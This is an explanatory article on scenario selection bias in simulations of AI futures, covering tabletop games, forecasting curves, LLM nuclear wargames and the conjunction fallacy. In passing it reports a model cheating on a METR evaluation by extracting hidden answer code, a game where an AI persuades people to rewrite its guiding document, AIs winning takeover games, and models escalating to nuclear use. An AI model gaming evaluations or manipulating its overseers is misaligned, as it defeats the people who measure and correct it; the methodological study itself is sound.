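# Scenario selection bias in simulations of AI futures, and how to cover the space of possible outcomes

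## What scenario selection bias is

Scenario selection bias is the gap between what a chosen set of scenarios suggests about the future and what the whole range of possibilities, properly weighted, would show. It can arise whenever someone draws general conclusions about the future from a handful of imagined futures. Research on artificial intelligence (AI) is especially prone to it. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but many questions about catastrophic risk from AI have no clear class of similar events to count, as the AI policy research group Convergence Analysis points out. Researchers therefore often turn to simulation, in the broad sense of setting up a possible situation and following it to an end.

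People simulate AI futures in four main ways. A written scenario is a narrative of how events might unfold. For example, *AI 2027*, by a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, gives the group's best guess at the coming decade of superhuman AI. In a tabletop exercise, people play governments, companies or AI systems in a developing situation, as in CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, a game about the race to build radically transformative AI. A computer model calculates results from equations. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), for example, estimates when milestones such as the full automation of coding will occur. In the fourth kind of simulation, language models replace the human players in a game, as in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), where they act for fictional states in simulated nuclear crises.

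The four kinds influence one another. The AI Futures Project drew on wargames when it wrote AI 2027, and the *AGI × Animals Wargame*, an exercise about the future of animal welfare, adapts a tabletop version of AI 2027. One group's assumptions can therefore appear in several studies that look independent.

### Starts, sequences and runs

A scenario is a description of one future, made up of starting conditions and the events that follow from them. The starting conditions are everything in place before the first event, including who leads, by how much, with what goals, and how fast capabilities grow. The event sequence is the events that follow, in order. A run is one play of a game or one execution of a model, from start to outcome. The outcome is whatever feature of the end state the researchers record, such as whether people still control their AI systems.

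Two groups that started *Intelligence Rising* from the same position could go through different sequences of events and end in quite different places. In the early form of the game, each turn represented two years, a facilitator narrated the result of every action, and play typically continued until transformative AI emerged. Later versions added fixed rules for resolving actions and generating random events.

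The number of runs in a study therefore doesn't show how many starting situations it covers. *The Prompt War* (2025), an experiment in which a language model decides on a military intervention, combines seven variables with two possible values each into 128 opening situations. It gives each situation to the model 100 times because the model's choice can vary between runs. That makes 12,800 runs from 128 starts, and the experiment repeats the design for five different wars. In *Infinite Potential*, a series of AI crisis exercises from the American research organisation RAND, all seven games on "Societal Warfare" began from a single scenario.

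The possibility space is the set of all combinations of starting conditions and event sequences that a study allows. It depends on which factors the researchers list, so a study that covers its own space completely may cover very little of another study's. The space also grows very quickly as factors are added. Convergence Analysis gives three examples. Three dates for the arrival of human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine combinations. Hua and Belfield, who studied European competition law under different paths of AI development, listed factors that combine in 486 ways. Kilian and colleagues listed 14 factors with 47 values in total, which give 15,116,544 combinations. These counts include only conditions, not the order of events.

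### Three questions for a simulation

People run simulations to find out what could happen, how often it would happen, or which plan holds up. A set of scenarios that suits one of these purposes may be useless for another.

A single run may be enough to show that something could happen. If the players of one game lose control of an AI system by a route that nobody had considered, planners now know of that route, however rarely the game would go that way. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, values the available methods largely because they widen the range of futures that people consider, though none of them predicts the future of AI reliably. If an outcome never appears, that is much weaker evidence that it couldn't happen, since the runs may never have come near it.

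To learn how often something would happen, a researcher needs proportions, and proportions depend on how many runs begin from each start.

To test a plan, an analyst keeps it constant, varies the scenario and looks for conditions under which the plan fails, so the set should include hard cases even when they are unlikely. Convergence Analysis observes that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario. Most strategies will work only in some, though, so someone then has to decide which scenarios are more likely.

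The UK Government Office for Science wrote *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) so that officials could stress-test policies. Its five narratives run from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and disruption stays modest, to "Take-Off", where misaligned AI systems (systems with goals their makers did not intend) gain significant control over critical infrastructure. The Office left out any intervention by the UK government so that officials could add their own and see what it changes. This is sensible for testing a plan, but the set would be a misleading guide to how often AI goes badly, because real governments respond, and the Office itself notes that more positive futures are possible with the right intervention. One dark narrative in five also doesn't amount to a 20% chance, and the Office puts estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its work.

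The same caution applies to the 26 games about loss of control in RAND's *Infinite Potential*. Each used one of five scenarios, and every game in the series is set in a future where advances in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, outpace governance. The games can show which powers and procedures officials would want in such a crisis, but not how likely governance is to fall behind, because RAND assumed from the start that it would.

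### The weighting formula

The question of frequency has a simple arithmetic behind it. Call the share of a study's runs that begin from a given kind of start its sampling weight. Call the share which that start ought to have, for the question asked, its target weight. Each set of weights adds up to 1. Then:

Reported share = sum over all starts of (sampling weight × chance of the outcome from that start)

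Wanted share = sum over all starts of (target weight × chance of the outcome from that start)

Scenario selection bias is the first minus the second.

In an invented example, the outcome is good 80% of the time when the leading government is cautious from the beginning, and 20% of the time otherwise. A research team runs only the cautious start and reports 80%. If a cautious start should have a weight of only 10%, the share of good outcomes across all starts is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.26, or 26%, and the bias is 80 − 26 = 54 percentage points.

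More runs from the cautious start will not reduce the bias. With 1,000 of them, the team's statistical margin shrinks to two or three points either side of 80%, but that is still the chance from a cautious start, not the overall chance. When there are only two kinds of start, the bias equals the error in the weight multiplied by the difference between the two chances, which here is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The bias disappears if the weights are right or if the start doesn't affect the outcome, but in real AI simulations the start often has a large effect. Reweighting the results afterwards can remove some of the bias, but only for starts that the team ran at least a few times.

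The chance of an outcome from a given start is itself an average over the event sequences that can follow. Suppose the 80% in the example comes from two equally likely sequences. Things go well 95% of the time if an early accident frightens everybody, and 65% of the time if there is no such accident. A facilitator who always introduces the accident because it makes the session livelier will estimate the chance at 95% instead of 80%. Selecting events within a simulation can therefore bias the result even when the start and the rules stay the same.

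A comparison of plans can use less exact weights, but it still has to include the awkward starting conditions. Plan A is the policy used for the figures above, and plan B is an alternative.

| | Cautious government | Any other start | Weighted 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80% | 20% | 26% |
| Plan B | 60% | 40% | 42% |

A team that looks only at the cautious start will recommend plan A. Plan B does better whenever the cautious start has a weight below one half, so two advisers who put that weight at 10% and 40% can both recommend plan B. A similar reversal occurs in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which uses a computer model of a leading AI developer and a follower. A ceiling on risk lowers the probability of catastrophe if the model leaves out the follower, but raises it if the follower races.

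It is harder to decide where the target weights should come from. AI futures are a standard case of deep uncertainty, in which experts do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities, and no formula supplies the missing numbers. But anyone who reports a share has effectively chosen weights, because counting every scenario once gives them all equal weight. In the example, equal weights would give 50%.

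### Plausible, probable, preferred

The word "plausible" causes much of the confusion over what a set of scenarios means. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol, 2018) combines definitions from the literature into one, in which a scenario is a story about the future that refers to external forces and should be possible and plausible. A scenario can meet this definition without being likely. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) likewise distinguishes scenario analysis from forecasting, since a scenario rests on plausible assumptions and need not extend past trends. A future is plausible if a careful reader can see how it might come about, and probable if it deserves a high weight. Many different futures can be plausible at once, but their probabilities can add up to no more than 1.

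The Government Office for Science separates possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures. Two scenarios from the AI Futures Project show why preferred futures need their own category. *AI 2027* was the group's best guess. In its successor, *AI 2040*, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything) by ten years. The group calls this scenario "a recommendation, not a prediction", though it considers it plausible enough to aim for. A reader who took both scenarios as forecasts would badly misjudge how likely the group thinks such a delay is.

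In practice, people do not distinguish "plausible" from "probable". Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, reports a controlled experiment in which participants gave values for extreme outcomes of clusters of driving forces. Some were instructed to consider "probable" outcomes, others "plausible" or "surprising" ones. The values given for "probable" and "plausible" outcomes did not differ significantly, and only "surprising" produced more extreme ones. If expert panels behave in the same way, a workshop that asks for plausible futures will tend to collect the ones its members already expect, and the set will be narrower than its organisers intended.

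### Selection bias and errors in the model

A simulation can also be wrong about what follows from a given start. In the formula, this model error affects the chances, while selection bias affects the weights. If the rules of a game make governments react too slowly, good outcomes will be too rare from every start, and choosing different starts won't fix that. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, treat the corresponding tasks as separate stages of a simulation study. Modellers specify what the model includes and leaves out, experiment with it, and check its validity, and each of these can go wrong separately.

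*Thumb on the scale* (2026) isolates the second kind of error. Its test exercise has seven roles, including an AI lab, a regulator, rival labs and the next generation of AI agents, and an AI judge decides what each move achieves. The experiment varies the judging while keeping the players' submissions and the dice rolls the same. Any change in the outcome must therefore come from the judge, including its random variation, which repeated trials measure. Every run has the same starting point and sequence of play, because if a changed ruling altered the course of the game, the players would face a different world and make different moves.

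Model revisions also belong on this side. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its forecasting model in December 2025, the expected date of full coding automation moved about three to five years later, in significant part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Whether an error is selection bias or model error depends on which factors the study allows to vary. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing companies. It starts from a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and about 40% under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Both figures are judgments borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and according to the paper, its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of catastrophe risk. If the 75% is replaced with 25%, the figure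 under the regime falls from about 40% to 10%. Running only the 75% case is selection bias if the study treats the danger at full speed as a factor that can vary. If the study treats it as a fixed part of the model, a wrong value is a model error. Researchers should state which treatment they use, because selection bias calls for more varied runs and model error calls for a better model.

### Where selection enters

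Somebody makes a choice at five points between the blank page and the published result.

- Factors. Whatever is missing from the list cannot vary. The Government Office for Science built its first set, in 2023, on five uncertainties: capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics.
- Combinations. Two extremes for each of those five gave 32 combinations, and the team discarded the ones it judged implausible or incoherent, which left 13. A rule of this kind is a consistency filter. It removes nonsense, and it can remove real possibilities too: the 2026 edition generally assumes that more capable AI will see wider use, while conceding that high capability and low adoption could coexist.
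- Starts. Experts voted the 13 down to the five they found most diverse and informative. Organisers of games choose on other grounds. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe exercises whose opening is always both an acute crisis for American security and a signpost on the way to transformative AI, so quiet beginnings never come up.
- Sequences. An author writes one chain of events for each start. In a game the chain depends on the players, the facilitator and the rules for random events.
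- Publication. Workshops usually end with between three and five written stories built on a short list of factors, and *Polyscene* (2026) counts the futures that nobody explores as a cost of the method. Editors also arrange what they print. For 2026 the Government Office for Science added a scenario with new themes, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities, and the mix of good and bad futures in the set is partly a result of that decision.

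## How starting conditions and early events decide the result

Early events matter most in a simulation when each event makes another of the same kind more likely. The simplest model of this is the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with a new ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

Neither colour has an advantage at the start, so red ends up with the majority half the time. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and red's chance of ending with the majority rises to 75%. If the second draw is also red, that chance rises to 87.5%.

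Three draws show why. The chance of red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The chance of red, blue, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12, and blue, red, red gives the same. The order makes no difference, so the chance of exactly two reds is 3/12, or one quarter. The chances of no reds, one red and three reds are also one quarter each. The pattern holds for any number of draws, so the final share of red is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0% and 100%.

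The draws therefore behave as if someone had fixed red's final share in advance by throwing a dart at random at a line from 0 to 1. Call this the share dart. Each draw is then another random dart, which counts as red if it lands to the left of the share dart. If the first draw is red, the share dart is the right-hand one of two. It is in the lower half of the line only if both darts landed there, which has a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance, so red has a 3/4 chance of ending with the majority. After two reds, the share dart is the furthest right of three, and red's chance of a majority is 1 − 1/8 = 7/8.

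A red draw has much less effect later on. In an urn that has reached 50 red and 50 blue balls, one more red raises the chance of a red majority from 50% to only about 54%. Starting with more balls also weakens the effect of early draws. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, a first red draw raises the chance of a red majority to 59%.

Over many draws, the share of red in a single urn settles, perhaps near 80%, and then barely moves. Another urn with the same starting contents and rules might settle near 30%, so the 80% is not a property of the process. Researchers can discover this only by running the process again from the beginning. If they start every run just after a red draw, they will report a 75% chance of a red majority when the full process gives 50%, a selection bias of 25 percentage points.

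### Self-reinforcing processes in AI

AI research may reinforce itself, since better AI systems can help build the next ones. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at the AI company Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that number very uncertain. For the published version, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

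Even if the estimate is right, it covers only one company's speedup. In the urn, drawing red makes red more likely and blue less likely on later draws. A leading developer would gain a lasting advantage in this way only if its AI sped up its own research more than its rivals' AI sped up theirs, and a study of Anthropic alone can't show that.

Other feedback loops are possible, though harder to document. A developer with the best model can attract the most customers and spend the income on computing power for its next model. A government that relies on one supplier may find it harder to switch each year. Parties to an international agreement have a reason to accept further inspections if the first ones go well, and a reason to cheat if someone violates the agreement early.

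Some processes tend to counteract an early lead. Rivals copy a successful method, regulators act against a dominant firm, and research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If each red draw added a blue ball to the urn, and each blue draw added a red one, the share of red would drift back towards one half whatever the first draws were. Infobae reports that METR saw no sign of a serious obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that conclusion.

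A game designer has to choose between such rules and may do so without noticing. For instance, a rule that gives players a bonus on their next dice roll after a success builds something like a Pólya urn into the game.

### The same game with a different cautious power

A person who played in two AI Futures tabletop exercises reports that they ended in opposite ways after the starting conditions were changed. In the earlier game, which resembled the "Plan A" scenario, the American government was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the player expects a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

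In the later game, "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent power. It considered both existential risk from AI and American dominance of AI unacceptable. Everyone else acted roughly as the player expects their real counterparts to, and this time the AIs won easily.

The player attributes the difference to what each country could expect without a deal. The United States had more computing power and international influence, so without an agreement it would probably win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover. China therefore had good reason to accept almost any American proposal that gave it a share of the benefits. When China proposed the pause, it had nothing comparable to offer an American government that was ahead and did not care about the risk. It couldn't persuade even economic partners such as Brazil to support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

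"Optimal China" began about nine months before superintelligence, when the United States already had a lead and China had few turns left to change that. One reaction to the game was that China could have pushed harder for a deal early on. The start date may have affected the result as much as which country was cautious.

Events during play also changed how much later events mattered. Missile strikes on data centres destroyed much of the world's computing power. A month of Taiwan's chip production then made up a larger share of the total, so control of Taiwan mattered more than it had at the start. The player also describes a more dangerous loop, in which people influenced by an AI rewrite the document that sets out how it should behave, bringing the document closer to the AI's own values. This depends on AI systems being very persuasive, and the player isn't sure that real ones will be.

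Two games cannot separate these causes. The players' decisions could also differ between games, as could the AI's goals, which the AI player draws at random. Even if both starts gave the humans an even chance, a pair of games would end in exactly this way one time in four. Ruling out chance would require several games from each start, and showing how much the date matters would require a version of "Optimal China" that opens some years earlier.

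### Weapons, objectives and deadlines

Language models can play the same crisis many times, which makes it easier to change one condition and leave the rest alone. An experiment published in 2026 by War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, had models act for two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first the models set their own agendas, and they avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations. The experimenters then gave Red new tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons, and the two states again found ways out of the crisis, this time without any demonstrations. Finally, the experimenters gave Red the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed.

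They had expected much more escalation from the outset, partly because of Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence*, which they cite as finding tactical nuclear use in 95% of simulations. Payne had three models, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. His overview of the results gives 95% as the share of games in which both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as alerts and posturing. He reports tactical nuclear use at rates of 86% for Claude, 79% for Gemini and 64% for GPT-5.2.

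The two accounts may still be compatible. Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself, so the three rates together mean that a side used tactical weapons in 32 of 42 cases. At least one side could therefore have used them in 20 of the 21 games, or 95%. But that figure overstates how often a typical player used them.

Payne's models escalated readily, but those in the later experiment did not. The later experimenters discuss an explanation from Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who point to training data that contains far more about coercive strategy and nuclear war than about de-escalation. The experimenters themselves suggest that escalation depends on the objectives of the game, but they acknowledge that they ran each set-up too few times to settle the question. Their design also differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players started without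 specified goals, and they wrote their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. The experimenters do not know which change caused the different results.

Judging by Payne's own figures, the set-up and the model both seem to matter. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold of tactical use in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it lost all its games without a deadline and won 75% of those with one. Training data alone cannot explain that change, because the model was the same throughout. Claude, however, typically escalated to about the same high level under both conditions. Payne cautions that each deadline was part of a particular scenario, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the story.

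The 64% for GPT-5.2 therefore depends partly on the tournament's mix of open-ended and deadline games. GPT-5.2 played a side six times in open-ended games and eight times in games with a deadline. On the same figures, its result would have been 17% with only open-ended games and 100% with only deadline games.

Payne included a rule that occasionally replaces a player's chosen action, at random, with a more aggressive one to represent accidents and miscommunication. GPT-5.2 twice reached full strategic nuclear war, the top of the scale, and both times it had chosen a less extreme action that this rule escalated.

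A better test of the two explanations would be to run several models with and without an explicit objective, and with and without a menu of moves. If every model escalated only when it had an objective, that would favour the experimenters' explanation. It would not quite rule out the training data as the cause, because models trained on much the same texts may all react to an objective in the same way.

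Running one model more often would not reduce its bias, just as more runs from a single start do not reduce selection bias. Averaging over many runs reduces random variation, but the model's bias is the same in every run, so it stays in the average. War on the Rocks compares this bias to a butcher's thumb on a scale, which inflates the reading however many times the butcher weighs the steak.

Comparing models from different companies can reveal where they disagree, but not a bias they all share. Detecting a shared bias requires comparing the models with something else, such as wargames played by people. These games are also an imperfect standard, because players are more inclined to act than people in a real crisis.

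### Levels and rates in a trend

In a forecast that extends a trend, the starting conditions include a level and a rate of growth, and the rate usually matters more. One such trend is METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert would need) that an AI model completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

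METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes. The time horizon has to double about 7.4 times to grow from 12 hours to 2,000 hours, roughly a working year.

| Trend since | Doubling time | Time needed | Horizon reaches 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 657 days | November 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 967 days | September 2028 |
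| 2019 | 196 days | 1,447 days | January 2030 |

These dates are an illustration, not a forecast. Changing the period used for the trend moves the result by 26 months.

The starting level is also very uncertain. Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling time of 131 days, the lower end gives a date of March 2029 and the upper end November 2027, a difference of about 16 months. So a twelvefold difference in the level moves the date less than a roughly twofold difference in the doubling time. Halving the level adds only one doubling, whereas a longer doubling time slows every doubling.

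METR cautions that it measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It also cautions that the trend depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR revised its tasks and testing software, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%.

Newer measurements have not made the starting level more certain. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating, such as the model extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, were describing the capabilities relevant to AI R&D as increasingly hard to measure.

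People also disagree about which rate of progress to project. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January figures, predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) accounts for a sizeable share of spending on computing power. METR later found faster progress at Anthropic, which is evidence against a slowdown.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam questions METR's measure itself. Using OpenAI's data on its internal use of AI, he argues that the length of real tasks AI can complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer must be able to mark the answers right or wrong. If Naam is correct, a model could reach 2,000 hours on METR's scale and still be unable to do a year of ordinary research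 work.

### When the shape of the curve outweighs the start

The table assumes that the doubling time stays constant. The forecasting model behind *AI 2027* gave substantial weight to a different curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. It began with a horizon of 15 minutes, here for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, and a first doubling of 4.5 months. titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what follows. The total time for all future doublings is

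4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then. The starting horizon does not appear in the sum, so the date would be the same even if AI began with a horizon of a nanosecond.

titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that name, credits a Reddit user with trying this out in the simulation. The user cut the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The simulation forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do a researcher's coding work much faster and more cheaply than a person. Even with the tiny starting horizon, its most likely arrival date was the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. On a curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, the same cut would delay every later milestone by more than 13 years.

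The AI Futures Project confirmed the mathematics in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) but objected to the test. In its view, the time for a doubling depends on how capable AI already is, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, which shifts the whole curve to the right. With a start at 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and the horizon would become infinite after about 160 years. This is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, because changing only one of two starting conditions that depend on each other describes a world that the modeller never meant to allow.

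It does not show that the curve has the right shape, though. titotal also fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both matched the past data about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. The 11 data points are too few to tell which curve is right.

The AI Futures Project agrees that many curves fit, but gives two arguments for the accelerating one. First, an AI that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which doubling at a constant pace would never reach. Second, long tasks depend on planning and noticing mistakes, and these skills carry over from one long task to another, so later doublings should come more easily. titotal doubts that the second argument holds for language models, which learn from examples and have far fewer examples of long tasks than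 of short ones.

The result depends heavily on how strongly the curve accelerates. If each doubling took 5% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the 45 months would become 90. The original model used 10% in every accelerating run, so its range of results left out this uncertainty. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, later used intuition to compare the difficulty of tasks of different lengths. His estimates implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks and about 30% between weeks and years, so no single percentage fits both ranges.

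The model also contained errors. When the AI Futures Project corrected those that titotal and another critic had found, and a few it found itself, the median date for a superhuman coder under Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

If varying the starting level has little effect on the result, researchers should check the curve before concluding that the start is unimportant, because the small effect may come from their equation rather than from AI development.

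### Splitting the variance

Researchers can put a number on the influence of the start if they have several runs from each one. They split the variance of the outcome, a standard measure of how much results differ, into two parts:

Total variance = variance between starts + average variance within starts

For an outcome that either happens or does not, the variance within a start is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate from that start. Take three equally weighted starts with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The overall rate is 0.5, and the parts are:

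Between starts: (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) / 3 = 0.107

Within starts: (0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09) / 3 = 0.143

The two add up to 0.25, so starting conditions account for 0.107 / 0.25, or 43%, of the variance. The remaining 57% comes from later events, including players' decisions and luck.

This share is not higher, even though success rates range from 10% to 90%, because the outcome of a single run is uncertain even at 90%, and that uncertainty counts as variance within the start. The start would account for all of the variance only if every run from the same start ended the same way and at least two starts led to different outcomes.

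The percentage depends on the weights. If the middle start has a weight of 80% and the other two have 10% each, the start accounts for only 13%, even though the success rates are the same. Anyone who reports such a figure should include the weights.

In Payne's tournament, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six open-ended cases and in all eight of its cases with a deadline. Whether the scenario had a deadline accounts for about 74% of the variance in whether GPT-5.2 used them. This figure is rough because there are only 14 cases, and two of them come from the one game GPT-5.2 played against itself.

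Small studies exaggerate the influence of the start because success rates from a few runs differ by luck. Even if the start has no effect, differences between starts will account for an average of (number of starts − 1) / (total number of runs − 1) of the variance when every start gets the same number of runs. For three starts with five runs each, that is 2/14, or 14%. With one run per start, it is 100%. The two AI Futures games had different starts, so all of the variance in their results is between starts, as it would be for any two such games with different endings.

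Researchers can assess early events in the same way, by grouping runs from the same starting conditions according to what happened first. In the Pólya urn, the first draw accounts for 25% of the variance in which colour wins the majority, and the first two draws together for 37.5%. If the opening event of a tabletop exercise had a comparable influence, the organisers would have good reason to vary it deliberately rather than leave it to the facilitator's preference.

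## How a few paths come to be favoured

People tend to write AI scenarios about futures that come easily to mind, and organisers build games around the situations they most want players to think about. Both habits favour some paths before the first run begins, so the scenarios are not a random sample of possible futures.

### Why detail makes a future seem likelier

A detailed story about the future is never more probable than its ending alone, because the ending happens whenever the whole story happens and can also happen in other ways. The detailed story can still seem more probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, because people rate two events together (a conjunction) as more likely than one of them alone.

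Two psychologists tested for it in 1982, first with 245 students in Canada and then with 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the second group were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. For each question, some people estimated the probability that an outcome would occur in 1983, while others estimated the probability that both the outcome and a possible cause would occur. The table gives the geometric mean of the answers, an average that reduces the effect of a few very high estimates.

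| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and American consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

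The forecasters gave the invasion and the break in relations together more than three times the probability they gave the break alone. The psychologists' explanation is that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred than how likely both are to occur. The first probability is higher, and it raises their estimate of the second.

Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none gave contradictory answers. The error appears only when the groups are compared. Readers of a published scenario are in the same position, because they see the full story and rarely estimate how likely the ending is on its own.

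Critics have suggested that people misread such questions and instead estimate how likely the break would be if Russia invaded. The psychologists tested this explanation with a question about a health survey of adult men. They asked students what percentage of the men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Those who made the error gave an average of 45%. A new group, asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave 59%. If misreading were the whole explanation, the two figures would have been similar. The psychologists also caution that they wrote their problems to provoke the error, so their results don't show how common it is elsewhere.

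Rewording the question in the health survey reduced the error. In the original version, 65% of students gave a higher figure for men over 55 with heart attacks than for all men with heart attacks. The error rate fell to 25% when the question asked for a number out of 100 men instead of a percentage, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. The organisers of a scenario workshop could make both changes by asking first in how many of 100 futures people lose control of an AI system, then in how many of those 100 futures this happens after a model is stolen.

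### Twelve likely steps

Suppose a story has twelve steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole path is

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 (twelve times) = 0.9¹² = 0.28, or 28%.

If a path has twelve steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the chance that every step so far has happened drops below one half at the seventh step. The whole path has a 28% chance, or 7% if the chance per step is 80%. A reader who checks the steps one by one will find each convincing, and may never notice that the path as a whole will probably not happen.

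The remaining 72% is spread across many futures in which at least one step fails. Each of these may be less likely than the written story, so the story can be the single most likely path and still probably be wrong.

However, 28% is the chance of this one path, and its ending may be more likely. If half of the other futures reach the same ending by different routes, the ending has a chance of 0.28 + 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.64. A critic who multiplies the steps of one story to dismiss its ending, or an author who makes every step convincing to establish it, still needs to know what happens on the paths that the story leaves out.

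The multiplication also requires the chance of each step given that the earlier steps have already happened. Fast progress in AI, for example, could make several later steps likely at once, so someone who estimates each step separately and multiplies the results may get a figure that is much too low.

### Storylines in energy forecasting

Some energy forecasts are old enough to compare with what happened. In *Uncertainty in Global and Regional Emissions from the Energy System*, Morgan collects old forecasts of US energy use in 2000 and finds that they did not do very well. The US Energy Information Administration kept bringing forward the year it expected China to overtake the United States in energy use, and China did so even earlier.

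Morgan, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and a colleague have argued that detailed storylines are likely to make forecasters even more overconfident. Added detail makes a storyline seem more probable, as in the experiments above, and makes it harder for people to imagine other routes to the same outcome, including equally likely ones. A reader convinced by an AI scenario may therefore watch only for the events it describes. Someone who finds one of its steps absurd, such as an AI escaping with a stolen password, may also conclude that nobody will ever lose control of an AI, overlooking the other ways that could happen.

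The record of energy forecasts shows overconfidence, but it doesn't show that storylines caused it, because many official forecasts were single figures with no story. The argument against storylines rests mainly on psychological experiments that tested short descriptions rather than the long, documented scenarios planners use.

Morgan guesses that forecasters keep publishing single predictions despite the record because a forecast that states no uncertainty is more persuasive in an argument, and because they may fear that admitting uncertainty would make them look less expert. He also points out that probabilities can be assigned to ranges of possible futures but not to a single exact path. A scenario in which one developer leads by exactly five months in March 2028 has practically no chance of coming true in every detail, but people can discuss the probability of a lead of three to nine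 months at some point in 2028. Scenario writers could therefore state such a range around each important event.

### A game built around a race

A study's purpose also influences which paths it contains. The five scenarios in *The future of AI*, by the European think tank CFG, range from a new AI winter, in which progress stalls, to an intelligence explosion. CFG chose them to be plausible, but also to give policy planners varied and thought-provoking starting points. That is reasonable, but a set chosen for contrast will usually contain more extreme futures than a random draw would.

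The purpose of *Intelligence Rising* also affects its rules. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws lessons from 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The game aims to explore plausible AI futures and to make people aware of catastrophic risks, and its designers describe it as mainly a teaching exercise. It deals specifically with race-like conditions. In the standard form, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. On each turn, they choose up to two policy actions and divide their research effort among possible advances in AI.

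Races were also among the main findings. When all research was public, the technology companies almost always began racing one another. Governments raced indirectly in most games, by funding or backing companies, and directly in a large minority. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it completing radically transformative AI, the most advanced level in the game. The few agreements to slow down or develop this AI jointly often broke down because a party cheated.

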